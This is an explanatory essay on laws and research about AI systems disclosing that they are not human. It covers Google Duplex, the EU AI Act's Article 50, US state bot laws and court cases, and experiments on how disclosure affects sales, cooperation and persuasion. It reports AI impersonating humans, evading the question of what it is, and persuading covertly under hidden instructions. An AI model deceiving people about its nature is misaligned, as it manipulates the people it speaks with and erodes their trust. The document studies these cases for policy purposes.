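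Walsh feared that an AI could impersonate someone people trust. People might also grow attached to a machine that seemed human, or have accidents because they assumed it had abilities it lacked. Walsh also thought other drivers could predict a self-driving car better if it carried a special plate, and poker players would want to know that an opponent never got tired. Walsh was less sure about labelling AI-written text, and thought readers might accept unlabelled stock tables but want a label on match reports.

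The 1865 law restricted vehicles more than safety required, as Walsh conceded, and society might one day repeal an AI version too. Such a warning is easiest to defend while a technology is unfamiliar. That part of the argument is weaker now that chatbots are common, though impersonation has become much easier.

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, proposed a shorter rule in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which appeared in The Community Voice. An AI system "must clearly disclose that it is not human". Another of his rules made an AI subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator, so that nobody could use "My A.I. did it" as an excuse. A version of the disclosure rule in Communications of the ACM names Twitter chatbots and poker bots among the systems that would have to identify themselves.

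The question became practical in May 2018, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings at a conference of a system called Duplex phoning a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings. Duplex said "um" and "mm-hmm" and never said it was software, and the staff who answered gave no sign of noticing. After heavy criticism, Google promised within days that Duplex would identify itself. A year later, Google told *The New York Times* that human callers started about a quarter of the calls, so a receptionist who had heard of Duplex could also mistake a person for a machine.

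Frank Pasquale, a law professor, included a ban on AI imitating people in four "new laws of robotics". *Humanizing Automation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists them: AI should complement professionals, should not intensify arms races, should not "counterfeit humanity", and should always indicate who created, controls and owns it. Pasquale chose the word "counterfeit" deliberately, as a comparison with money. Enough forged banknotes make real ones lose value, and Pasquale expects the same to happen to human relationships if machines can freely mimic speech and emotion.

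The philosopher Daniel Dennett took the comparison further in *The Atlantic* in 2023. He called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted to outlaw creating them (quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*). His main concern was democracy, which depends on the informed consent of the governed. *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (Wadler, 2023) reproduces the argument that powerful companies and governments could use fake people to control us by capturing our attention and exploiting our fears. This prediction is much more alarming than anything that happened at the salon.

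### What the notice would protect

These writers give several reasons for telling people, and the reasons support different rules. One is that deceiving people is wrong even if it does them no harm. The receptionist was patient with a caller that could not appreciate it, and might have spoken differently to a machine. The seriousness of the deception depends on what the designers did. Google built the "mm-hmm" into Duplex to make it sound natural. When Walsh asked Apple's Siri in 2015 whether it was a computer, it replied, "I can neither confirm nor deny my current existential status." That was a joke, but a serious product that avoided the question would be hard to defend. A plain text box that asks the plumber for a tax return is much less misleading.

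Preventing manipulation is a stronger reason for disclosure when a conversation could change what someone buys, believes or gives away. Unlike a dishonest salesperson, a program can talk to thousands of people at once and adapt to each. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the cognitive scientist Ben Bergen warns that many people would like to use bots to obtain social security numbers or win votes. If voters knew that a hundred friendly accounts belonged to one campaign's software, they could count them as one opinion. But a disclosure rule protects voters only if the campaign obeys it.

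People also need to know whom to hold responsible, which they cannot learn from the label "AI" alone. Suppose an agent agrees to buy the plumber's old van and the money never arrives. The plumber needs the buyer's name, which Pasquale's rule on creators, controllers and owners would provide but Walsh's red flag would not.

The last reason is to protect trust in ordinary conversation, which matters even to people who never meet a bot. Once salons expect calls from machines, receptionists may hang up on a customer who stammers or uses a speech device. This is the best argument for a general rule, because a receptionist who doesn't mind talking to software cannot accept that harm on behalf of other callers. It is also the hardest of these harms to measure.

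| Case | Main ground for telling people | What they could do with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Duplex phones a salon | Avoiding deception, and trust in phone calls | Speak more simply, or ask for the customer |
| A chatbot takes the plumber's application | Avoiding deception | Check an important answer with staff |
| Hundreds of bots praise a candidate | Protection from manipulation | Treat them as one voice |
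| A companion app talks to a lonely user every night | Protection from manipulation | Decide how far to rely on it |
| An agent buys the plumber's van | Responsibility | Find out who has to pay |
| A bot joins a poker game | Avoiding deception | Leave the table |

### Whether people can tell

A notice would add little if people could already recognise an AI. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen tested whether people can in a study of nearly 500 participants, released in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026. Each judge chatted by text with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed this three-party test in 1950.

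In a UC San Diego study, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person in 73% of five-minute chats when the model was told to play a particular character. With the same kind of instructions, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B was picked 56% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference from the people it competed against. Without those instructions, the models were picked only 36% and 38% of the time. Some of these results reflect poor guessing, because judges also picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time. Models could still pass as human in a second experiment that gave judges 15 minutes.

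The judges knew that one of the two was a machine. The plumber has no such warning and is thinking about a van, so he or she would probably be worse at recognising the same system. Few banks tell their chatbots to make jokes and typing errors, so a typical commercial chatbot is easier to recognise than the best performer in the study. But a firm that wants to hide its software needs only a page of instructions to do so.

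Newer results suggest that the problem extends beyond American English. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finns to recognise ChatGPT 5.2, partly because everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written language on which models mostly train. They asked the model to write its own instructions so that, if it passed as human, their prompting could not be the reason. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided.

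The judges scored 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means that everyone is right. Because the sample was small, their true ability could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.36. The more useful finding is that judges who relied on language did worse than chance, often because they took slang or a missing comma as proof of a human author. Those who asked about memories and feelings, or tested known weaknesses of language models, did somewhat better.

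Imitating a particular person seems to be harder. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, gave a language model ten years of one researcher's private messages and asked the researcher's friends and colleagues to tell the two apart. The judges chose the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. In another 10 rounds, they chose between the model and a friend who was also pretending to be the researcher, and they picked the model 7 times. Neither result differs clearly from chance. Still, the study shows that what Walsh fears, an AI posing as someone we trust, is now easy to imagine.

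The evidence on speech is more reassuring, though the technology is changing fast and the data are already old. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues played recorded conversations to 397 people and collected 2,968 judgments up to September 2025. Listeners mistook the nine voice systems for humans in 7% to 31% of trials, while they judged real English speakers to be human in 87% of trials and real Chinese speakers in 70%. Rhythm, emotion and an overly helpful manner revealed the machines more than what they said. People familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%, so a voice that its designers easily recognize as AI may still fool many of the people it calls.

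### Who must tell, and when, in the EU

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The provider has this duty even if another firm runs the system, so if the plumber's bank bought its chatbot, the supplier has to build in the notice. If the bank developed the chatbot itself, or modified someone else's and put its own name on it, the bank is the provider. Unlike the Act's high-risk rules, this duty covers old chatbots as well as new ones.

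Article 50(5) also requires the information to be clear, distinguishable and accessible to people with disabilities, and to be given no later than the first interaction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat one prominent notice at the start of a session as enough in most cases. Reminders are probably needed when the system gives financial advice, handles complaints, talks to children or acts as a companion. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks.

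A firm can't satisfy the rule with a line in its terms and conditions, a tone at the start of a call, or a general statement that "services on this website use AI". Calling the chatbot an "assistant" is also too vague, since banks employ human assistants.

No notice is necessary if the AI's role would be obvious in the circumstances to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", according to the wording on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act* page. The European Commission limits this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. A coding tool that only professional developers can use would qualify, as would an internal help system for trained staff. A provider can't rely on the exception for a chatbot open to the general public, because children and people who know little about AI may use it. The Turing-test results support this strict reading, since even judges who were looking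 for a machine often chose wrongly.

The rule covers only direct interaction. If a clerk uses AI to draft a message to the plumber, then properly reviews and sends it, the bank does not have to mention the AI. The guidelines warn providers not to avoid the duty by citing the mere possibility of human review. But rubber-stamping would be as hard to prove here as it is with loan scores.

Under the guidelines, AI agents should disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act, which would tell the plumber who was buying the van. Article 50(1) itself mentions only telling people that they are dealing with an AI. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could decide that a provider need not disclose whom an agent acts for.

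Police may use undercover AI agents without disclosure if the law authorises it. But a system the public uses to report crimes must identify itself as AI, and the guidelines say this includes banks' fraud hotlines. Turing tests remain legal in Europe because researchers are exempt if they build a system only to study whether people can recognise a machine.

### Narrower laws elsewhere

Most other laws apply to fewer conversations than Article 50 or demand less.

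| Law | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (2019) | Anyone who uses an online bot to promote a sale or influence a vote | They may not knowingly deceive people about the bot's identity, and a clear notice protects them from liability |
| Utah (2024, narrowed in 2025) | Businesses that use generative AI with consumers | They must disclose it if a consumer clearly asks, and licensed professionals must volunteer it in high-risk exchanges |
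| Maine (2025) | Businesses that use chatbots in trade | They must tell consumers if a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human |
| New York (2025) | Operators of AI companions | They must tell users at the start and at least every three hours in a long session |
| California's companion law (2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | They must tell anyone whom the chatbot could reasonably mislead, and remind known minors every three hours |
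| South Korea's AI Basic Act (2026) | Firms that offer generative or high-impact AI | They must tell users in advance |
| Council of Europe convention (open for signature since 2024) | Countries that ratify it | They must seek to ensure that people receive notice, "as appropriate for the context" |

California's 2019 law targets manipulation, so a prosecutor has to show intent to deceive. It also applies only online, so it would not have covered the Duplex call to the salon. The laws on AI companions deal with attachment and dependence, and leave out ordinary customer service. Maine's law is closest to Article 50 because it depends on what a reasonable person would believe, whatever the business intended.

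The plumber's bank would therefore have to put a notice on its chatbot in Maine if the chatbot could pass for human, and in South Korea if it ran on generative AI. In Utah, the bank might have to disclose that the chatbot was AI only if the plumber asked. Neither companion law would require anything of the bank. The Council of Europe convention would not bind it directly, since each country decides how to carry out its own promise.

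### Enforcement and the dispute over state laws

National authorities enforce most of Article 50. The European Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain. The rule has applied for only four months, less time than a contested investigation usually takes, so it is too early to tell how strictly the authorities will apply it.

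American experience suggests that the wording of a law affects whether anyone uses it. California's bot law has produced little visible enforcement in seven years, perhaps because intent is hard to prove. The state's law on companion chatbots may have more effect, because users who suffer harm can sue for at least $1,000 per violation without waiting for an official to act. South Korea can fine a firm up to 30 million won (about €18,000) for failing to give notice, but the government promised a grace period of at least a year.

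The US government may weaken the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though such an order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The privacy group EPIC has opposed each federal attempt since then and contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

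Congress has more power to do so. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan are sponsoring a draft bill from June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. The chatbot laws might survive, depending on how a final bill defined development, because a duty to tell users that they are talking to AI concerns how a firm uses AI more than how it develops it.

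### What public bodies owe citizens

The case for disclosure is stronger for public bodies than for most businesses, and it extends to software that citizens never talk to. A customer who dislikes a bank's chatbot can try another bank, but nobody can choose a different tax office. Public bodies can also refuse benefits and impose penalties, and in a democracy they have to justify how they use that power.

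Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which federal departments have had to follow since April 2020, covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. A department must tell people in plain language before it uses such a system on their case and give them a meaningful explanation afterwards. It must also publish an assessment that places the system at one of four levels of impact. At the two highest levels, where a mistake would do the most harm, a human must make the final decision. The directive would not normally cover a chatbot that only answers general questions.

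The UK relies on a public register, in which central government departments must record any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly, such as a chatbot. Departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the register had contained only 33 records that January. A register is most useful to journalists, researchers and members of parliament, who can look for patterns across departments. Someone chatting about a late benefit payment is unlikely to consult it, so they need a notice on the screen.

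Since 2025, California has required state agencies that use generative AI to communicate with people about services or benefits to disclose it and explain how to reach a human employee. A claimant who receives a message wrongly saying that a benefit has ended then knows that AI wrote it and how to contact a person.

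## The case against a general duty to disclose

Most disclosure laws cover particular businesses, products or public bodies. A general duty would require disclosure from anyone who uses AI to talk to people or make content, whatever the purpose. Its critics mostly accept that bots and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people) can do harm, but doubt that labelling everything is a good way to prevent it.

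### Forcing people to speak

American lawyers have developed this objection furthest, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Regulating Bot Speech*, Lamo and Calo (2019) asked how a rule that every bot must identify itself would fare under that amendment. Such a rule would spoil art that depends on the audience not knowing whether a bot is involved, even though the bot could still say anything else. Their example is @MagicRealismBot, an account that posts storylines and may or may not be automated.

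The rule would also be poorly suited to the harm. Ten thousand bots can make a politician look popular or flood a discussion with abuse even if every account is labeled as a bot. Voters could not tell from the labels that one campaign owns all the accounts.

US courts are more tolerant of disclosure rules for businesses, which must often state plain facts so that consumers aren't misled. Lamo and Calo therefore think that disclosure rules for commercial and election-campaign bots could be lawful. The plumber's bank would probably have little chance of avoiding a chatbot notice on free-speech grounds. For most other speech, a state that compels disclosure must pass "strict scrutiny" by showing that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than necessary.

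Laws on AI-generated political content have repeatedly failed that test. California's AB 2839 restricted deceptive digital content about candidates and elections, and allowed satire only with a label. Christopher Kohls sued after making a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California agreed that protecting elections was a compelling interest, but struck the law down because the state had not shown that fact-checking, replies from opponents or narrower laws would fail. The judge wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke", and in many videos the label would have filled the screen.

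Five months later, in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck down a similar state law, which required a disclaimer throughout a deceptive election video, in letters as large as the largest text on screen. One plaintiff, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post an AI-generated picture of the governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels", but preferred to post nothing rather than add a disclaimer.

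In September 2026, a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing its AI campaign ad law against a former legislator and a political committee (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026). The law required disclaimers on negative advertisements with AI-generated content (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026).

These rulings have a limited reach. The California order protects only the people who sued. More than half of US states have passed laws on election deepfakes, according to a count by the campaign group Public Citizen cited in The Washington Times (2026). Another California law, which requires candidates and political committees to disclose AI in their advertisements, remained in force after the judge first blocked AB 2839, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads*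 (2024). The Supreme Court held in 2012 that a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false, but the law professor Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that some courts may decide "it's different when it's a deepfake".

Defenders compare AI labels to the notices identifying who paid for a campaign advertisement, which the Supreme Court has upheld. The California court rejected this comparison for satire, because adding a label changes a creative work. A more promising defence is to narrow the law. Weaver (2018), in *Everything Is Not Terminator*, argued that specific revisions could make California's bot bill constitutional, and the version that passed is limited to sales and votes. Narrowing the law is a good defence of disclosure in those two areas, but defenders who rely on it largely concede the case against a general duty.

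### Proving you are human

A duty that applies only to bots can also threaten people's anonymity. Lamo and Calo imagine an eccentric Twitter account that keeps criticising a local politician. The politician reports it as an unlabelled bot, and a prosecutor investigates. If a person runs the account, they have to prove it, probably by giving their name. The US Supreme Court has long protected anonymous political speech, and in 1995 it struck down an Ohio law against unsigned campaign leaflets.

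In 2019, Lamo and Calo thought that a person accused of being a bot could usually prove otherwise by holding a conversation, though they expected this to get harder, and it has. In the UC San Diego study, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the real people it competed against, so chatting fluently with an investigator is now very weak evidence that an account holder is human.

False accusations of being a bot could outnumber correct ones. Suppose 5,000 of a platform's 100,000 accounts are unlabelled bots, and its software flags 90% of the bots and 5% of the people. It would flag 4,500 bots and 4,750 people, so people would make up just over half of those who had to prove they were human.

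Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act avoids much of this by placing the duty on the provider. An inspector can test a bank's chatbot without identifying any anonymous user. But if someone runs an AI model on a home computer and posts the results under a false name, the authorities would still have to find out who owns the account to enforce a general duty. Lamo and Calo suggest penalties for falsely reporting a person as a bot, which might at least deter the politician.

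They also worry that labels would make all bot speech easy to block. A platform might ban it to avoid disputes, and a foreign government could silence automated critics without working out which accounts were bots. This objection seems weaker, because many users would reasonably want to filter out bots, and a government that censors its critics can already search for them by topic.

### What "made with AI" would cover

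A label is useful only if it separates things readers care about. The table lists ways to use AI in an article, from least AI to most. The numbers are invented, and they leave out the five articles in every hundred that use no AI in this example.

| What the AI did | Articles per 100 | What a reader might want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the spelling | 25 | Nothing |
| Suggested clearer sentences | 20 | Probably nothing |
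| Translated the article | 5 | That the wording is not the writer's own |
| Summarised the writer's sources | 15 | Whether the writer read them |
| Wrote a draft that the writer checked and rewrote | 15 | Who checked the facts |
| Wrote the article, which an editor skimmed | 5 | That the check was brief |
| Wrote and published the article by itself | 10 | That nobody checked it |

If the law required a label for any use of AI, 95 of the 100 articles would carry one. Seeing the label would raise a reader's estimate of the chance that nobody had checked the article from 10% to only 10.5%. If only articles in the last two rows needed a label, that chance would be 67% for a labeled article, which is worth knowing. But publishers would then have a reason to exaggerate how carefully their editors read, and an outsider could hardly verify their claims.

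Service work has the same problem. A clerk who sends replies drafted by software might rewrite each one or just click "send", and Lamo and Calo noted that it would be especially hard to write rules for such mixtures of human and bot. Definitions can also become very wide. Hawaii's law listed several AI techniques and then added "digital technology", so a deceptive picture that someone had edited by hand could also need a disclaimer.

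The California court also found AB 2839 too vague, but for a different reason. The law covered content "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's electoral prospects, and voters may react differently to the same video. The state's lawyer would not say whether it covered the Harris parody.

Supporters of disclosure can answer that a label should describe what happened. "Software wrote this article and nobody checked it" is far more informative than "made with AI". The line is easier to draw in a conversation, because a customer mainly wants to know whether a person is reading the messages and deciding how to reply. This answers the objection for most chatbots, though a clerk who supervises twenty chats at once is still a hard case. The answer is weaker for writing, because people and software can share the work in many more ways.

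### Punishing the harm instead

Suppose the bank's chatbot tells the plumber that repaying the loan early is free, and the bank later charges €600. The same mistake by a human clerk would have cost the plumber just as much, and a notice that the chatbot was an AI would not have corrected the answer. On this view, the law should hold the bank to the answer, whether a clerk or a chatbot gave it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal did roughly that when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares.

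Lamo and Calo likewise advise governments to start with existing law when bots harass people, exploit the elderly or interfere with elections. The California court pointed to defamation, copyright and privacy law. It also suggested a narrower law could cover false statements about when, where or how to vote, which would be just as harmful if a person made them.

However, existing law often acts too late. Fraud generally requires that someone relied on a lie and suffered a loss, which is one reason the court would not treat AB 2839 as a fraud law. A voter who stays home after hearing a faked voice has no financial loss to prove in court. Hawaii's expert argued that deepfakes are memorable and spread too quickly for corrections to catch up. The plaintiffs' expert replied that written lies spread the same way, and that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces their reach. The Hawaii court considered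 replies and corrections a viable alternative, but the test it applied puts the burden of proof on the state, so its ruling does not show that they work well.

The objection is therefore strongest when a customer can prove a loss and recover it, and much weaker when the harm is spread over thousands of people or nobody discovers it. A notice can also prevent a loss if it leads the plumber to confirm the repayment terms with staff before signing.

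### Rules that only honest people follow

A bank that tells customers when they are dealing with AI may lose some trust and sales, while a criminal impersonating the bank will leave out the notice. In August 2026, Mike Masnick made a similar complaint on Techdirt's *deepfakes* page about the EU's rules on marking AI content and the watermark that Anthropic adds to its model's text. He argued that the burden falls most heavily on people who use the technology properly. A disclosure rule could even help the criminal, because people used to seeing notices may assume that a message without one comes from a person.

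A disclosure rule binds honest people more than criminals, but so does every law, so this is not a complete objection. A missing notice is also easier to prove than an intention to cheat, so the authorities can act before anyone loses money. And legitimate firms run many of the conversations that people have with AI. These firms can have good reasons to hide the AI, as Google's Duplex showed, and a disclosure rule can change what they do. Defenders of the rule have a strong case if they claim only that a notice protects customers from a bank's sales department, since it does little to protect them from thieves.

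### Narrower duties

A legislature could ban only the deceptive use of bots, as California's bot law has done since it took effect in 2019. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* recommends that law as a possible template, because broader labelling rules could threaten anonymity and lead platforms to remove lawful human speech. Its weakness is that intent must still be proved. *I Smell a Bot*, a Houston Law Review comment, proposes expanding the law's commercial part so that the law no longer appears to single out political speech. It also proposes adding measures beyond transparency. In a short article for BuzzFeed News, Calo and Lamo suggested holding platforms accountable for doing too little about bots.

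A duty to answer truthfully when asked, like Utah's basic rule, is easy to follow and doesn't interrupt ordinary conversations. It would rule out evasions like Siri's joke about its existential status. But people who suspect nothing, like the staff who took Duplex's calls, don't ask, so the duty would mostly help people who already know a lot about AI.

Disclosure could also be required only in high-stakes conversations, meaning those that might affect someone's money, health, legal rights or vote. But conversations change. The plumber might ask when the branch opens and be discussing a €15,000 loan ten minutes later. Most banks would find it simpler to show the notice from the start, so for them this rule would work much like a general one. The rule would mainly exempt artists, game designers and firms whose bots handle trivial requests. Legislators would have to decide whether a lonely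 person's attachment to a companion app counts as high stakes.

The most ambitious alternative leaves bots unlabelled and lets people prove that they are human. In a well-designed system, an issuer such as a government office checks once that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then certifies a secret number on their phone. When the person joins a website, the phone combines the secret with the site's name to produce a code, and sends it with a mathematical proof that an approved issuer certified the secret. The code is the same each time the person joins that site, so they cannot open a thousand accounts there. Other sites receive different codes, and no site receives the person's name.

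Such a credential would have solved much of the problem in Lamo and Calo's example, because the critic could have proved they were human without giving a name. But someone still has to check that each applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's irises, and Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting that data in March 2024. An issuer could also leak its records, or a government could refuse credentials to its critics. If most websites required a credential, people would have to register before they could speak anonymously there.

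The credential also proves only that an account is linked to a person, not that the person wrote the message. People could rent out their credentials. If each rented for €50, a campaign could run a thousand apparently human accounts for €50,000, which would deter a prankster but not a well-funded political party.

### Being misled without losing anything

Suppose the bank's chatbot calls itself Anna, says it once broke a wrist too, and answers every question correctly. The plumber gets the van and learns months later that Anna was software. The plumber lost no money and would have made the same decisions knowing this, so it is unclear whether the bank did anything wrong.

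Some people would say it did, because the plumber offered sympathy and personal details under a false impression. A stranger who secretly reads someone's diary wrongs them even if nothing comes of it. Others would point out that call-centre staff sometimes use invented names and executives sign letters their assistants wrote, and that few people feel cheated by either.

Both sides can condemn the story about the wrist because it is a lie, but they disagree about a chatbot that answers politely and never mentions what it is. Supporters of a general duty to disclose assume that this silence is also deceptive, which depends on what people expect. In 2018, a receptionist could assume that a caller who said "um" was human. If people come to assume that every chat window is software, silence will mislead fewer of them. Pasquale, though, would count losing the assumption that we are talking to other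 people as part of the damage.

Anyone who thinks the silence wrongs the plumber has a reason to require a notice, even if it doesn't change what the plumber does. Those who disagree will want evidence of harm before requiring one, and may be satisfied with a ban on AI posing as a person and a duty to answer truthfully when asked.

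## What disclosure does to the people who receive it

Experiments can measure what a notice changes, but they cannot settle whether a bank wrongs the plumber by letting "Anna" pass for a person. The results are easy to misread because people often treat three questions as one: whether people noticed the disclosure, whether it changed what they believed or did, and whether it left them better off. A plumber who reads the notice and closes the chat has noticed and reacted, but may have missed out on a good loan.

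Most of the studies answer one or both of the first two questions. Very few measure whether anyone ended up better off.

### Sales calls

The best-known experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. They were customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%.

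Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to prejudice. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although undisclosed chatbots had matched the good salespeople. On this reading, disclosure hurts both the firm and the customers who would have been happy with the product.

The same figure can support the opposite conclusion. If four in five buyers would have refused had they known the caller was an AI, the information mattered to them, and consumer law often asks whether a missing fact would have changed a customer's decision. Customers may also have sensible reasons to want a human caller, such as being able to ask a question the script does not cover. The experiment measured purchases, not whether the product was worth buying, so its results cannot show which reading is right. If the product was bad, the notice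 saved people money, even those who refused out of prejudice.

A later field experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) had a voice chatbot call 11,000 truck drivers for YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches drivers with loads. Identifying the chatbot at the start made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. The gap between 80% and 11% is not very surprising, since a driver looking for work has more reason to stay on the line than someone receiving a sales call. A driver who hangs up may lose a paid job, so it is easier to argue here that the reaction harmed the driver.

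Both experiments tested old technology. The sales chatbots followed a highly structured script, and a working paper on the truck drivers, *Chatbots in Logistics*, dates from December 2022. Customers with more experience of AI also reacted less strongly in the sales experiment, and far more people have that experience now. The 80% figure is therefore a poor forecast of how a notice would affect a bank's sales in 2026.

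### Cooperating with a machine

Researchers can use a cooperation game to see what a person's reaction costs them. The usual game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both cheat.

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency-efficiency tradeoff in human-machine cooperation* (2019), Bonnefon, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a cooperation game repeatedly against a bot or another person. According to Scientific American, nearly 700 volunteers took part. The researchers told half of the volunteers the truth about their partner and misled the rest. Bots drew more cooperation than humans did, but lost that advantage when participants knew they were playing a bot. This bias persisted even after many rounds with a cooperative bot. Mittelstadt, an ethicist, nevertheless told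 Nature Middle East (2019) that people should have a right to know when they are dealing with a bot in most situations, or at least wherever an interaction could harm them.

Distrust is only one possible reason for the bias. Disclosure can also make people more willing to exploit an AI. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, cite earlier research in which people expected an AI to cooperate as often as a human would, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

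Their own experiment used a current model, GPT-5.2, and 234 participants. Each player earned 30 points a round if both cooperated and 17 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 37 and the other player nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. The AI mostly copied its partner's last move. Over five rounds with such a partner, someone who always cooperated would earn 150 points, and someone who always cheated would earn 37 + 4 × 17 = 105.

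Participants who could not talk to the AI cooperated in 49% of rounds. Cooperation rose to 84% with a single chat before the game and to 85% with a chat before every round. Participants who chatted with another human before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI, but this gap was borderline significant and had faded by the last three games.

The 2019 result still holds for earlier bots. Because the new experiment was designed so that nobody would mistake the AI for a person, it can't show whether a hidden AI would have done even better. Other recent studies that Anwar and Georgalos cite find that people cooperate less when they know they are dealing with an AI. But the loss of cooperation clearly isn't inevitable when people can talk to the AI.

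Knowing what the partner was also changed how people played. The most common strategy was to copy the other player's last move when playing a human, and to always cooperate when playing the AI. Cooperation broke down so rarely that the two strategies are hard to tell apart, but if people really are less guarded with an AI, one designed to exploit them could do them a lot of harm.

### Changing people's minds

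Lawmakers often hope that a label will make people more critical of what they read. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

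The arguments moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Labeling them as AI-written made almost no difference compared with no label, and the margin of error rules out an effect larger than about 2 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so inattention does not explain the result. Older participants, however, found the argument less persuasive with the AI label than with the human label.

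Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI rather than a human. The results may conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Gallegos and colleagues compared people's views before and after reading, and someone can rate an argument poorly and still be swayed by it.

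The most relevant test for chatbots took place in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's disclosure rule took effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the on-screen notice varied.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
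|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label and banner identifying the AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and hide that goal | 6.3 points |

Almost everyone who saw only the label remembered it, but 98–99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. People did not already know the chatbot's purpose, and telling them halved the effect. Those who were told argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they did not leave early. They also wanted tougher penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

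It is less clear that the warning left participants better off. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to use facts and evidence, so participants may have resisted good arguments along with bad ones, and opinions on policy can't be marked right or wrong. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which people were easily persuaded, and the warning might have less effect once people had seen it often.

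Covert persuasion may also be weaker outside such experiments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) studied 3,160 people recruited to use a chatbot platform. Some of them got a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income, but only when the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. Over eight weeks it moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' views by 0.36. If the standard deviation were 25 points on a 100-point scale, those shifts would be less than 1 point and 9 points. The participants had signed up to use a chatbot, so a notice that they were talking to an AI would not have revealed that it was trying to persuade them.

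### Admitting to using AI

The clerk who drafts a reply to the plumber with AI, then signs it, may lose the plumber's trust by disclosing this. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The transparency dilemma* that people trust a person less after that person admits to using AI. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. They attribute the loss of trust to people seeing work done with AI as less legitimate. Neither rewording the admission nor making it compulsory prevented the loss, though it was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

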